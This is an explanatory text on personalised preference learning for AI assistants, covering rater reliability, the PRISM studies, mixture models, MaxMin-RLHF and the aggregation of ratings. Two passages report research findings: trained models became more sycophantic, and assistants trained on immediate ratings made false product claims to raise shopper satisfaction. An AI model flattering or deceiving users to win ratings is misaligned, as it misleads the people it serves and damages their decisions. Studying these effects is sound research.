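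The Spearman-Brown formula also gives the weight w. In this case, r is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between people, 100/500 or 0.2. For the average of four answers, the formula gives a reliability of 0.5. A developer can therefore use the reliability of a person's average as its weight.

Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it makes estimates worse for unusual people. In the example, a person's own average would be more accurate for anyone whose settled score is more than about 17 points from the group's mean. If personal differences follow a normal distribution, that is about one person in twelve. For someone whose settled score is 30 points below the mean, the expected squared error would be 250 with shrinkage and 100 without it. Choosing a better group to shrink towards would reduce the problem, because fewer people would be far from the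 mean.

### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

The examples so far concern one kind of reply, but a personalised assistant has to predict how someone will react to new ones. It can learn how much weight the person gives to features such as length, or it can ask them what matters to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested both approaches on PRISM, using 29,347 opening replies rated by 1,396 people.

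Before their conversations, participants had scored the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues checked whether people who put an attribute above their other priorities also gave higher ratings to replies that had more of it. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute:

| Measure of the attribute | Example for factuality | Average link between priorities and ratings |
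|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Weighted mix of twelve text features | Weights chosen to predict how factual people found replies | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinions of the model | How factual they found the replies they chose from that model | 0.85 |

The last column shows how many extra rating points a standard increase in the attribute adds for each standard deviation by which a person ranked that attribute above their other priorities. The third row suggests that people have some idea of what they want, and that counting numbers and capital letters is a poor way to measure factuality. From the first row alone, one might conclude that people don't know what they want.

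A general liking for good models does not fully explain the third result. When the researchers paired each priority with other people's opinions about a different attribute, the average link was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis. The measure describes the model that wrote a reply, not the reply itself. The effect is also small compared with the 52 points that a participant's ratings typically spanned within one conversation. The evidence for the middle row is weaker, because its confidence interval included zero once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the weights.

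Length had a much larger effect, although the survey never asked about it. Among replies to the same prompt, a standard increase in length went with 5.56 more rating points. People who had asked for shorter replies in their comments after earlier conversations gave length less weight later, and those who had asked for longer replies gave it more. Developers may therefore do better to ask someone directly how long replies should be than to infer it from the person's broad priorities. The software that searched the comments missed around four fifths of such requests, so the finding about comments comes from the people who made their wishes most explicit.

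People also seem to show stable differences in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues measured the weight on length in units of each person's own spread of ratings and found an average of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies when other features are equal. Five of the twelve text features showed such stable differences after correction for multiple tests. That finding depends on the researchers' statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it for length.

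### How many conversations would be enough

People can differ in stable ways even when nobody can measure those differences in a particular person. To test whether they could measure one person's weights reliably, Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations randomly into two halves and estimated the weights from each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged only 0.021 across the twelve features.

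People could still have stable personal tastes despite this result. When the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the size they had estimated, the correlations were only 0.006 to 0.044. The median participant had six conversations, so each half usually contained about three.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of how many conversations would be needed. Setting the reliability of the average to 0.5 and solving for k gives

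k = (1 − r) / r = 0.979 / 0.021 ≈ 47

Here k counts blocks of three conversations, so reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 140 conversations. This estimate is rough because a correlation near zero is hard to measure precisely, and a small change in it greatly changes the result. For example, the correlation of 0.044 from the simulation for length would imply about 65 conversations. The calculation also assumes that further conversations would resemble the first six and that the person's tastes would not change.

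So many conversations are needed mainly because each one reveals so little. Participants saw at most four short opening replies per conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that a person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as the average weight varied between people. If each conversation had revealed its own weight exactly, six would have been enough for a reliability of 6/7, or 0.86. It should therefore help to have people rate more replies to each prompt and to deliberately vary the length of those replies.

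With all six conversations, the formula gives a reliability of 0.042/1.021, or about 0.04. A shrinkage estimate would then combine about 4% of a person's own weights with 96% of the pooled weights, so personal weights should hardly change the predictions. Chen and colleagues found this when they predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher in a conversation held out of the training data.

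A pooled model with no personal information was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding personal weights, shrunk towards the pooled ones, lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Adding people's stated priorities brought no detectable gain, and adding demographic information lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. The largest gain was 0.13 points, which came from adding either the comments from a person's other conversations or the person's past liking for particular models. Only the gain from comments had a confidence interval above zero, and the researchers had not corrected that interval for their twelve comparisons.

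Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible pooled model raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.13 points from the best personal information. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the scores, which is useful to a developer who needs to know how satisfied someone will be. For predicting which reply someone will prefer, a developer with six conversations per person would gain more by improving the pooled model first.

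More data from a person helps only if the learning method can use it. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) analysed a simplified language model that reads a new person's past choices and predicts the next one without retraining. They proved that the model can stay wrong about some people even with an unlimited number of their past choices.

For example, suppose every choice is between a long reply and a short one. One person picks the long reply 73% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Another picks it 95% of the time, which means a gap of 3. If a long choice counts as +1 and a short one as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.91. A learner that multiplies every average by 2.16 gets the first person's gap right but gives the second a gap of only 1.96. It will predict that the second person picks the long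 reply 88% of the time, however many choices it is trained on.

Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone contain too little information, but their proof concerns only one simple learner that makes this kind of linear prediction. In the setting they analyse, fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula to the new person's choices would approach the right answer as the choices accumulated, provided they covered all the relevant features. Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and this may well reduce the number of choices needed.

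### The same people two years later

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning PRISM participants in PRISM-X the statements they had written about how an AI system should behave. Although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

Agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than producing them again, and 47% of participants made changes when they had the option, though mostly small ones. The statements were also general, and someone can hold the same broad view for two years without rating individual replies consistently enough to reveal a personal pattern.

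Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. All but some versions of the last were built on the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B:

- the standard model, with no training on PRISM
- a pooled model, trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings but with an additional input for each person
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant in words

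The personalised model took ten learned vectors as extra input, placed before the person's prompt. Each person's vectors were a weighted mix of components shared by everyone, and the training objective combined fitting the individual with fitting a generic user. Like shrinkage, this lets the model draw on everyone else's ratings when a person has given few.

After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model 5.78 points above the standard one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. The personalised model's 1.46-point lead over the pooled model was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first was not. Three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own, without tailoring the model to the individual.

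The small lead fits with what Chen and colleagues found in the same people's original ratings. It may also reflect how old those ratings were. Another possible explanation, from Kirk and colleagues, is that a pooled model may already give suitable replies to people who return to the same topics, because it has learned what people who ask about those topics tend to like.

Prompting the model with a written description of the participant worked worse than using the standard model. Participants chose the prompted model's opening reply in 17.7% of trials and the standard model's in 22.0%. Much of this difference seems to come from the prompted model's shorter replies, and Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with more capable models.

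Both kinds of training also made the models more sycophantic. A language model scored every conversation for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and the pooled and personalised models together scored 0.50 points higher than the other two. Participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, with length and three other traits held constant. If sycophancy caused those higher ratings, it contributed about 1.1 points to the trained models' advantage. Estimating each person's preferences more accurately would not remove that problem, and might make it worse for the people who like flattery most.

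Kirk and colleagues also report how consistent people were with themselves, which they used as a benchmark for language models that imitated the participants. In 68.8% of trials, the model that a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first. Participants gave both answers in the same trial, after the same conversations, so the figure measures agreement between two ways of answering. A retest on another day could give a higher figure because the format would be the same, or a lower one because people would have forgotten their first answers. The 68.8% therefore can't serve as the reliability r in the Spearman-Brown formula.

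### Feedback after the consequences

Even a perfect estimate of what someone likes in the moment can be a poor guide to their interests. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable purchase would be worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. An assistant falsely says that one model has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure this is true. When rating the advice, the shopper therefore expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. Honest advice would have led to no purchase, worth 0. Asking for another rating would give the same result until the television arrived and the shopper found it was worth −1.

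Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse this as a difference between foresight and hindsight. An immediate rating depends on the outcomes the rater expects, so the assistant can raise it by changing those expectations. A rating given afterwards depends on what happened, so the assistant gains less from a false promise.

Real outcomes can take months to appear and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the shopper, decided what to buy after talking to the assistant, and was then told whether the product met the requirement. It then judged which of two conversations had served it better. The simulation may get some outcomes wrong, but training gives the assistant no reason to distort its claims as long as those claims do not influence the simulated outcomes.

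When the researchers trained assistants on immediate feedback instead, simulated satisfaction rose while the value of the shoppers' decisions fell. They then tested one assistant of each kind on 200 people recruited online, 100 per assistant. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service straight away, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

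| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two assistants' ratings differed by only 0.05 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Collecting more ratings then would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have shown that one assistant was misleading its customers. In the additive model, false beliefs that the assistant creates in everyone are part of the systematic error b, but learning the outcome can correct those beliefs.

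The experiment shows how the assistants affected people, but not how well an assistant would learn from people's own hindsight, because the training feedback came from a simulated judge. The researchers also told participants what they needed, so it was clear whether a purchase had met those needs. In ordinary life, people may discover what they needed only after months of use, or blame themselves when an assistant's advice was bad. If a chatbot encourages someone not to apologise to a friend, that person may never find out what an apology would have achieved.

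Outcomes also depend on luck, which adds noise to judgments made in hindsight. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. If a rater sees one result of each, the bad advice will look better in 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of cases, and the two will look equally good in half. With a hundred results of each, the bad advice would almost never look better.

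## Sorting people into groups with shared preferences

Suppose 60% of raters choose the shorter of two replies nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose the longer one nine times in ten. Short replies then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of all choices. The total would be the same if every rater had the same weak preference and chose the short reply 58% of the time. A developer would want to offer two styles of reply to the divided population and only one to the uniform population. But if each person answers only once, the developer can't tell which population the raters come from, however many raters there are.

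Two comparable answers from each person can. In the divided population, a person's two answers match 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of the time, whichever group the person belongs to. In the uniform population they match 0.58² + 0.42², or 51% of the time. More generally, let m be the average probability of choosing the short reply, and let s² be the variance of that probability between people. Then

probability of a match = m² + (1 − m)² + 2s²

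The excess over 51% therefore measures how much people differ. In the divided population s² is 0.15, so the standard deviation is about 0.39. The two answers should concern different pairs of replies, so that people can't repeat a remembered answer.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for methods that choose the parameters with the lowest total error on the data, which includes nearly all reward-model training. No such method can reliably estimate how much people differ when the choices are anonymous, but pairs of choices from the same person are enough. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) extends a similar result to datasets with many questions. Anonymous choices show which way the population leans overall, but asking more questions doesn't show what explains the split.

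Two answers per person can show that people differ, but not that they form two groups. Suppose 40% of raters always choose the short reply, 24% always choose the long one and 36% pick at random. Short replies again win 58% of choices, and a person's two answers again match 82% of the time. Ten answers per person would distinguish this population from the one with two groups. About 24% of people in this population would choose the short reply four to six times, compared with about 1% in the other.

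### Fitting a mixture of groups

A *mixture model* assumes that each rater belongs to one of a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward function, and that nobody knows in advance which raters belong to which group. The usual way to fit one is *expectation-maximisation* (EM). It starts with a guess at each group's reward function and uses it to calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each group. It then refits each group's reward function, weighting each rater's answers by that probability, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

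Suppose four raters each make ten choices and pick the short reply 9, 8, 2 and 1 times. We first guess that one group picks short replies 60% of the time, the other picks them 40% of the time, and the groups are the same size. The four raters' probabilities of belonging to the first group are then 96%, 92%, 8% and 4%. Using these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the groups' rates changes them from 60% and 40% to 81% and 19%. After another round or two, the rates settle at 85% and 15%, and two raters almost certainly belong to each group.

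The result depends on the starting guess. If both groups started at 50%, every rater would be equally likely to belong to either, and the groups would never separate. Less obviously bad guesses can still lead EM to a mediocre solution, so developers should run it from several starting points and keep the best fit.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, write the membership probability as

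probability that rater i belongs to group k = ρₖLᵢₖ / (sum of ρLᵢ over all groups)

Here ρₖ is the group's assumed share of the population, and Lᵢₖ is the probability that the group's reward function assigns to all of the rater's answers together. Raters don't have to answer the same questions, because a reward function can score any reply.

Take a rater who has picked the short reply four times out of five. In the opening example, the group that likes short replies would produce those answers with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.0656, and the other group with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00009. Multiplying by the groups' shares gives

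(0.6 × 0.0656) / (0.6 × 0.0656 + 0.4 × 0.00009) ≈ 99.9%

If the groups are only weakly separated, picking short replies 60% and 40% of the time, the two probabilities become 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.0518, and 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or 0.0154. The same calculation then gives about 84%, up from the 60% the developer would have assumed before seeing any answers. To be 99% sure, the developer would need the rater to pick 11 more short replies than long ones, which would take a typical member of the group about 55 answers. With the well-separated groups, a lead of two is enough, and a typical member reaches it in about three answers.

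*MoPLEx* (2026) used simulated raters to show that the method can work poorly when there are too few answers. When each ranking covered only two replies, and so recorded a single choice, EM never fully recovered the groups, even with 100,000 rankings. With three or four groups, it assigned raters to groups hardly better than chance.

Developers also have to decide how to assign raters whose group is uncertain. *Soft* assignment, as in the four-rater example, splits a rater's answers between groups. *Hard* assignment puts each rater entirely in the most likely group, which keeps the groups distinct but can leave a small group with so few answers that its reward function mostly fits noise. Kim and colleagues use a compromise they call *leaky* EM, in which each rater counts fully in the most likely group and has a weight of 0.05 in every other group.

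Leakage makes a small group's reward function more stable, but it also mixes in other groups' preferences. If a group has 5 raters and the other groups have 25 in total, each outside rater's answers get a weight of 0.05, so together they count as much as 1.25 raters (25 × 0.05). That is 20% of the total weight in the small group's training data.

### Choosing the number of groups

EM will sort raters into as many groups as the developer requests, whether or not that many exist. A common way to choose the number is the *silhouette score*, which compares each rater's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to group people who had labelled texts as sexist or not. For Spanish texts, two groups scored best, but one of them would have put people who called 7%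 of texts sexist with people who called 89% sexist. The researchers chose three groups instead, which cut the average gap between a person's rate and their group's rate from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points.

For English texts, dividing the raters into three groups gave the best score. On average, the groups called 22%, 44% and 64% of texts sexist. They could be three kinds of people, or three parts of a continuous range from lenient to strict. The number of groups sometimes depends little on the raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) bases it on the available computing power and data, and recommends an odd number so that the groups can vote on a final label.

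A more informative test is to hide some of each rater's answers, fit models with different numbers of groups, and keep the model that best predicts the hidden answers. But this test can also miss a small group, because a few people's answers barely affect the average accuracy. Developers should therefore also check the accuracy for individual raters.

A small group is especially easy to miss when the developer allows too few groups. Suppose 98 raters pick short replies 90% of the time, 98 pick them 70% of the time, and 4 pick them only 10% of the time. The developer allows two groups and assigns each rater to the group that best fits their answers. On average, putting the four dissenters with the 70% raters fits the data better than giving them their own group and merging the two large sets. The model then predicts that the dissenters will choose short replies about 68% of the time. Allowing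 a third group would correct this prediction, but collecting more answers per person would not.

Allowing more groups creates a different risk, that one of them will consist of people who answered at random. In the earlier example with 36% random answerers, a three-group model would fit the data well and find a group that appears to like short and long replies equally. People who are inconsistent for other reasons, like those in the kidney study whose answers and priorities both shifted, could also end up in this group. A model trained for this group will learn from noise.

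An even split can come from real but opposed preferences as well as from random answers. *Equal Affection or Random Selection* (Chen, Kong and Lu, 2021) proposes telling the two apart by asking people to predict what others will choose. If people split evenly between cats and dogs, dog lovers will probably still predict more votes for dogs than cat lovers will. If people don't understand a question and choose at random, their predictions should not depend on their choices. The method measures how informative a whole group's answers are, so it could check a suspicious group but not identify which individuals answered at random. It would also class a group as uninformative if its members understood two replies and liked them equally.

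That last confusion does little harm in training, since neither kind of person provides a reason to favour either reply. Repeating questions, or estimating each rater's accuracy along with the groups, would help to identify people who answer at random, but not people who always click on the longer reply to save effort, because they give the same answers as people who prefer long replies.

### Groups, sliding scales and demographics

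Groups are a poor fit when people differ by degree. Suppose people's chances of choosing the short reply are spread evenly from 10% to 90%. Two groups would have averages of 30% and 70%, so the model would be wrong by 20 percentage points about the people at either end. A *continuous embedding* avoids this by giving each rater a short list of numbers, such as

reward for rater i = aᵢ × (score for brevity) + cᵢ × (score for warmth)

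Everyone shares the two scoring functions, and the model learns each rater's aᵢ and cᵢ from that rater's answers. In practice it learns the scoring functions too, so they needn't correspond to anything with a name. Hard groups are the special case in which only a few combinations of a and c exist. PRISM-X's personalised model, which mixed shared components for each participant, works similarly to an embedding.

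But the model has to estimate several numbers for each person, whereas a group model only has to choose one of a few groups. Groups are also easier to inspect. Kim and colleagues point out that powered exoskeletons in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user's own version but manageable for three versions.

A developer can place someone who has just signed up in a demographic group, because this requires no data on their preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give social and cultural background as one of the main reasons preferences vary, and mention race, ethnicity, age and gender. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a rater's reliability also depends on background. But a trait that is related to a preference on average can still predict an individual's preference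 poorly.

Suppose people under 30 are divided like the population in the opening example, while among older people the shares are reversed. A model given only a person's age would predict that someone under 30 chooses short replies 58% of the time. It would favour short replies for every young user, though 40% of them strongly prefer long ones. That is a stereotype, even if the average is correct. If the model also used people's answers, a single choice of a long reply by a young user would lower the probability that they belong to the group that likes short replies from 60% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or 14%.

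This suggests using demographics, if at all, as a starting point that a person's own answers can override. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu made predictions on PRISM, adding demographic information slightly reduced accuracy. This is some evidence against relying on demographics, but they did not compare demographic groups with groups based on answers. A fair comparison would fit both kinds of groups to the same raters and test them on the same answers, withheld from fitting.

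Grouping people by their answers can also reproduce demographic groups without anyone noticing. For example, most members of an ethnic minority might end up in a single group with a poor model. So developers may still need demographic data to check how well a system serves different people, even if they leave that data out of the model.

### Tests with real workers and simulated raters

Most evidence that grouping helps comes from simulated raters, but *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) is a small study of real people. It used a public dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. A language model learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, and the researchers used these lists to sort the workers into two groups. They trained one reward model on everyone and one on each group,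 then counted how often each model picked the summary the worker had preferred.

The pooled model was right 52.1% of the time, and the group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers call the work preliminary. The paper doesn't report margins of error or the number of test comparisons. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the margin would be about one percentage point either way. The paper also doesn't break down the pooled model's accuracy by group, so we can't tell whether one group's choices were simply easier to predict.

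The groups may not be real. The researchers measured how similar two workers' lists were on a scale from −1 to 1, and the highest similarity they mention for the 16-number lists is 0.45. The 21 workers form 210 pairs, and about seven pairs would have reached 0.45 if all the lists had been random. The study therefore provides little evidence either for or against grouping.

Kim and colleagues had clearer results, but all 30 of their users were computer scripts. Each script labelled short clips of a simulated walking robot as good or bad. For one type of robot, the script scored each clip on energy efficiency, steady posture and regular gait, and labelled it good if a weighted average of the scores exceeded 0.5. The weights differed from user to user. In some tests, the researchers also added errors to 16% or 28% of the labels.

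In a test with 50 labels per user, researchers compared their leaky EM method with methods that estimate each user's preferences separately and then group the users. They judged the groups by silhouette score, calculated from the users' true weights. With two groups, leaky EM scored 0.64 and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, respectively. Grouping users by separate estimates works badly when each estimate is noisy, and the problem gets worse as the groups become finer. EM instead learns the groups and their rewards together.

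The researchers then trained a robot controller for each group and measured how well it satisfied the group's members. With 50 or 100 labels per user, controllers for three or five groups generally did better than a single pooled controller, a separate controller for each user, or two methods based on continuous embeddings. This held for average satisfaction and for the average among the worst-off 30% of users. The worst-off users' average score was also higher with leaky EM than with hard assignment for all four robots, and the largest increase was from 0.364 to 0.481.

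The advantage of groups depended on how many labels each user gave. In tests on one robot with 10 to 500 labels per user, groups did much better than separate controllers when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, but separate controllers had the highest average satisfaction at 500. This fits the amount of data, because three equal groups of ten users with 50 labels each also have 500 labels per group.

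When there were few labels, the pooled controller was best or nearly best for the worst-off users. Its performance for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels, which the researchers attribute to increasingly conflicting signals. A developer who mainly cares about the worst-off users may therefore do better not to divide users into groups when data are very scarce.

Unlike people, these scripts score clips on three fixed features, keep the same preferences throughout, and share no bias beyond the random errors that the researchers added. The researchers also had to simplify the embedding methods for robots, because they were designed for language models. The results therefore show that grouping can work when people fit the model's assumptions, but not how often people do.

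Simulation can also make grouping look better than it is. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a pooled reward model with separate models for three groups raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% among 60 simulated raters. The gain is inflated because the pooled model did worse than chance. The paper also calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, though each had 20 members, and it calls the setting noise-free, though raters followed their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time.

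### Using the groups in training

Once a developer knows the groups, the most direct approach is to train a reward model and an assistant for each. New users then need to answer some questions or choose a style before the developer can match them to an assistant. If the developer wants a single assistant for everyone, it has to combine the groups' rewards.

Training one reward model on everyone's feedback combines the groups' preferences in proportion to each group's share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this pooled model therefore differs from a group's own reward model by at least an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. In their film-review example, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained language model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

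A developer can correct part of this by weighting each group by its share of the intended users instead of its share of the raters. But a genuine minority would still have little influence. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a different rule, *MaxMin-RLHF*, which they base on the egalitarian principle in the theory of collective choice. After finding the groups with EM, it trains the assistant to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Invented rewards for three replies show the difference:

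| Reply | Group that likes short replies (60%) | Group that likes long replies (40%) | Weighted average | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Long | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |

The weighted average ranks the short reply first, and MaxMin ranks the medium one first. Chakraborty and colleagues call their proof about pooled training an impossibility result. MaxMin only partly avoids the problem, because it still produces one assistant, which can't give both groups their favourite reply.

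MaxMin also needs more information than the raters' choices provide. Choices identify only differences in reward, so the developer could add 5 to all the rewards of the group that likes long replies and fit the data equally well. The lower of the two groups' rewards for the short reply would then rise from 2 to 7, compared with 6 for the medium one, so MaxMin would switch to the short reply. The weighted average would still favour the short reply. To use MaxMin, a developer therefore has to decide what counts as being equally well off in different groups.

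A false group of random answerers can seriously undermine MaxMin. Its reward function is nearly flat, so suppose it gives every reply a reward of 1. That is no higher than any other reward in the table, so all replies tie under MaxMin. According to *MPO* (2025), competing objectives also make training unstable, and fitting several reward models makes it expensive.

MaxMin does badly for small groups too, although it is meant to protect them. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin served both groups comparably well only once the minority reached about 20%. A group's separate reward model learns only from that group's answers, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority contributes 100,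 so its reward model's error is about ten times that of a model trained on all 10,000.

SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of features from everyone's answers and a separate set of weights on those features for each group. A group's parameters are Bw, where the matrix B is common to all groups and w is specific to that group. The paper derives an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's share. That seems optimistic, because the method still has to learn a group's weights from that group's own answers, and it couldn't learn them for a group that gave none.

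In their experiments, the researchers assigned comparisons to a majority and a minority and generated the choices from formulas. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted positive text (70% of its score) and brevity (30%). For school maths problems, both groups gave correct answers 20% of their score. The majority otherwise wanted brevity, and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score:

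| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of MaxMin training with the true rewards, which reached 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for maths. Shared features helped at every minority size for film reviews, but only at 10% or less for maths. Perhaps the maths groups had too little in common, so the shared features held the minority back once it had enough answers of its own. The maths results are also erratic. MaxMin scored much lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and the reported margins of error are far too small to explain the drop, probably because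 they leave out differences between training runs.

The researchers also gave both methods the group label for each comparison. With real raters, a developer would first have to discover that the 1% minority existed. A group that small is easily merged into a larger one before either method can help it.

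## Combining judgements across people

Raters who want the same thing from a reply still make mistakes, and a developer can correct some of these errors by asking several people the same question. The best way to combine their answers depends on the question. When two replies give different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, and the votes are evidence about which. But votes between replies that differ only in tone may reflect different tastes.

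### Majority votes on questions with a right answer

Suppose five raters judge whether a reply is correct, and each independently gets it wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if three or more of them err, which happens 16% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. In his *jury theorem*, published in 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

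The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. On a misleading item, such as a confident reply with an invented source, each rater might be wrong 55% of the time. The majority vote of five raters would then be wrong 59% of the time, and that of 25 raters 69% of the time.

Real datasets contain both kinds of item. If a fifth of the items are misleading in this way and the rest are ordinary, one rater errs on 35% of all items, a majority of five on 25% and a majority of 25 on 15%. Adding more people after that makes the results worse, with a majority of 101 erring on 17%. The error rate approaches 20% as the group grows, because the majority already gets nearly all the ordinary items right but errs on more and more of the misleading ones. In this example, the votes on misleading items are close, which would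 at least give a developer a reason to consult an expert, but if 90% of raters fell for the invented source, the vote would look like a clear consensus.

### Errors that raters share

The theorem assumes that raters err independently, but people who work from the same instructions or have the same gaps in their knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. If each rater's error has variance s² and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then

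variance of the average error = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent errors has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of raters*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.1, the raters count as about 9 independent raters, since 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 100/10.9. An unlimited number of raters would count as only 1/r, or 10.

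Combining judgements reduces error more when the people recruited have less in common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider 1,000 raters who work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster and none between clusters. These raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The same 1,000 people in clusters of ten would be equivalent to about 526. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration because, according to the paper, nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

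The programming test by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how high the correlation between evaluators' errors can be. Two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the truth. Removing the part that the truth explains leaves a correlation of (0.63 − 0.49²)/(1 − 0.49²), or about 0.51. At that level, any number of evaluators would be worth no more than two whose errors were independent. Those evaluators were judging difficult programs in a few minutes, so errors on easier tasks may be less correlated.

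How a developer selects raters can also affect how much the raters' errors overlap. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. This may have removed careless people, but also people who would have noticed what the researchers missed. In its 2022 research on RLHF, Anthropic instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as treating raters as sources of evidence, rather than as people who extend the designers' judgement.

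### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Majority voting counts every rater equally, even if one of them is far more accurate than the others. A developer who knew the right answers could measure each rater's accuracy, but would then have no need for the raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, which contain errors of measurement and often have no known true answer to check against. They used expectation-maximisation, the procedure that can also sort raters into groups. Here the unknown is the right answer to each question:

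1. Estimate the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the current estimates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge whether each of 100 replies is correct. They all agree on 45 replies. Ana disagrees with the other two on 13, Ben on 21 and Chloe on 21. If the majority were always right, Ana's error rate would be 13%, and Ben's and Chloe's would each be 21%.

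For simplicity, this example assumes that correct and incorrect replies are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. With the first estimates of the error rates, the majority is 99% likely to be right when all three raters agree, 87% likely when Ben or Chloe dissents, and only 68% likely when Ana does. Recalculating the error rates with these probabilities gives 15% for Ana and 26% for each of the other two. Repeating both steps eventually brings the estimates to 10% and 30%. Ana is then 62% likely to be right when the other two disagree with her, so the algorithm uses her answer instead of the majority's on those 13 replies. If the estimates are right, the share of wrong answers falls from 13% to 10%.

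The weight in the third step comes from the odds. If a rater is right with probability p, a vote for one of two answers is p/(1 − p) times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong. Each independent vote therefore multiplies the odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each rater has the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

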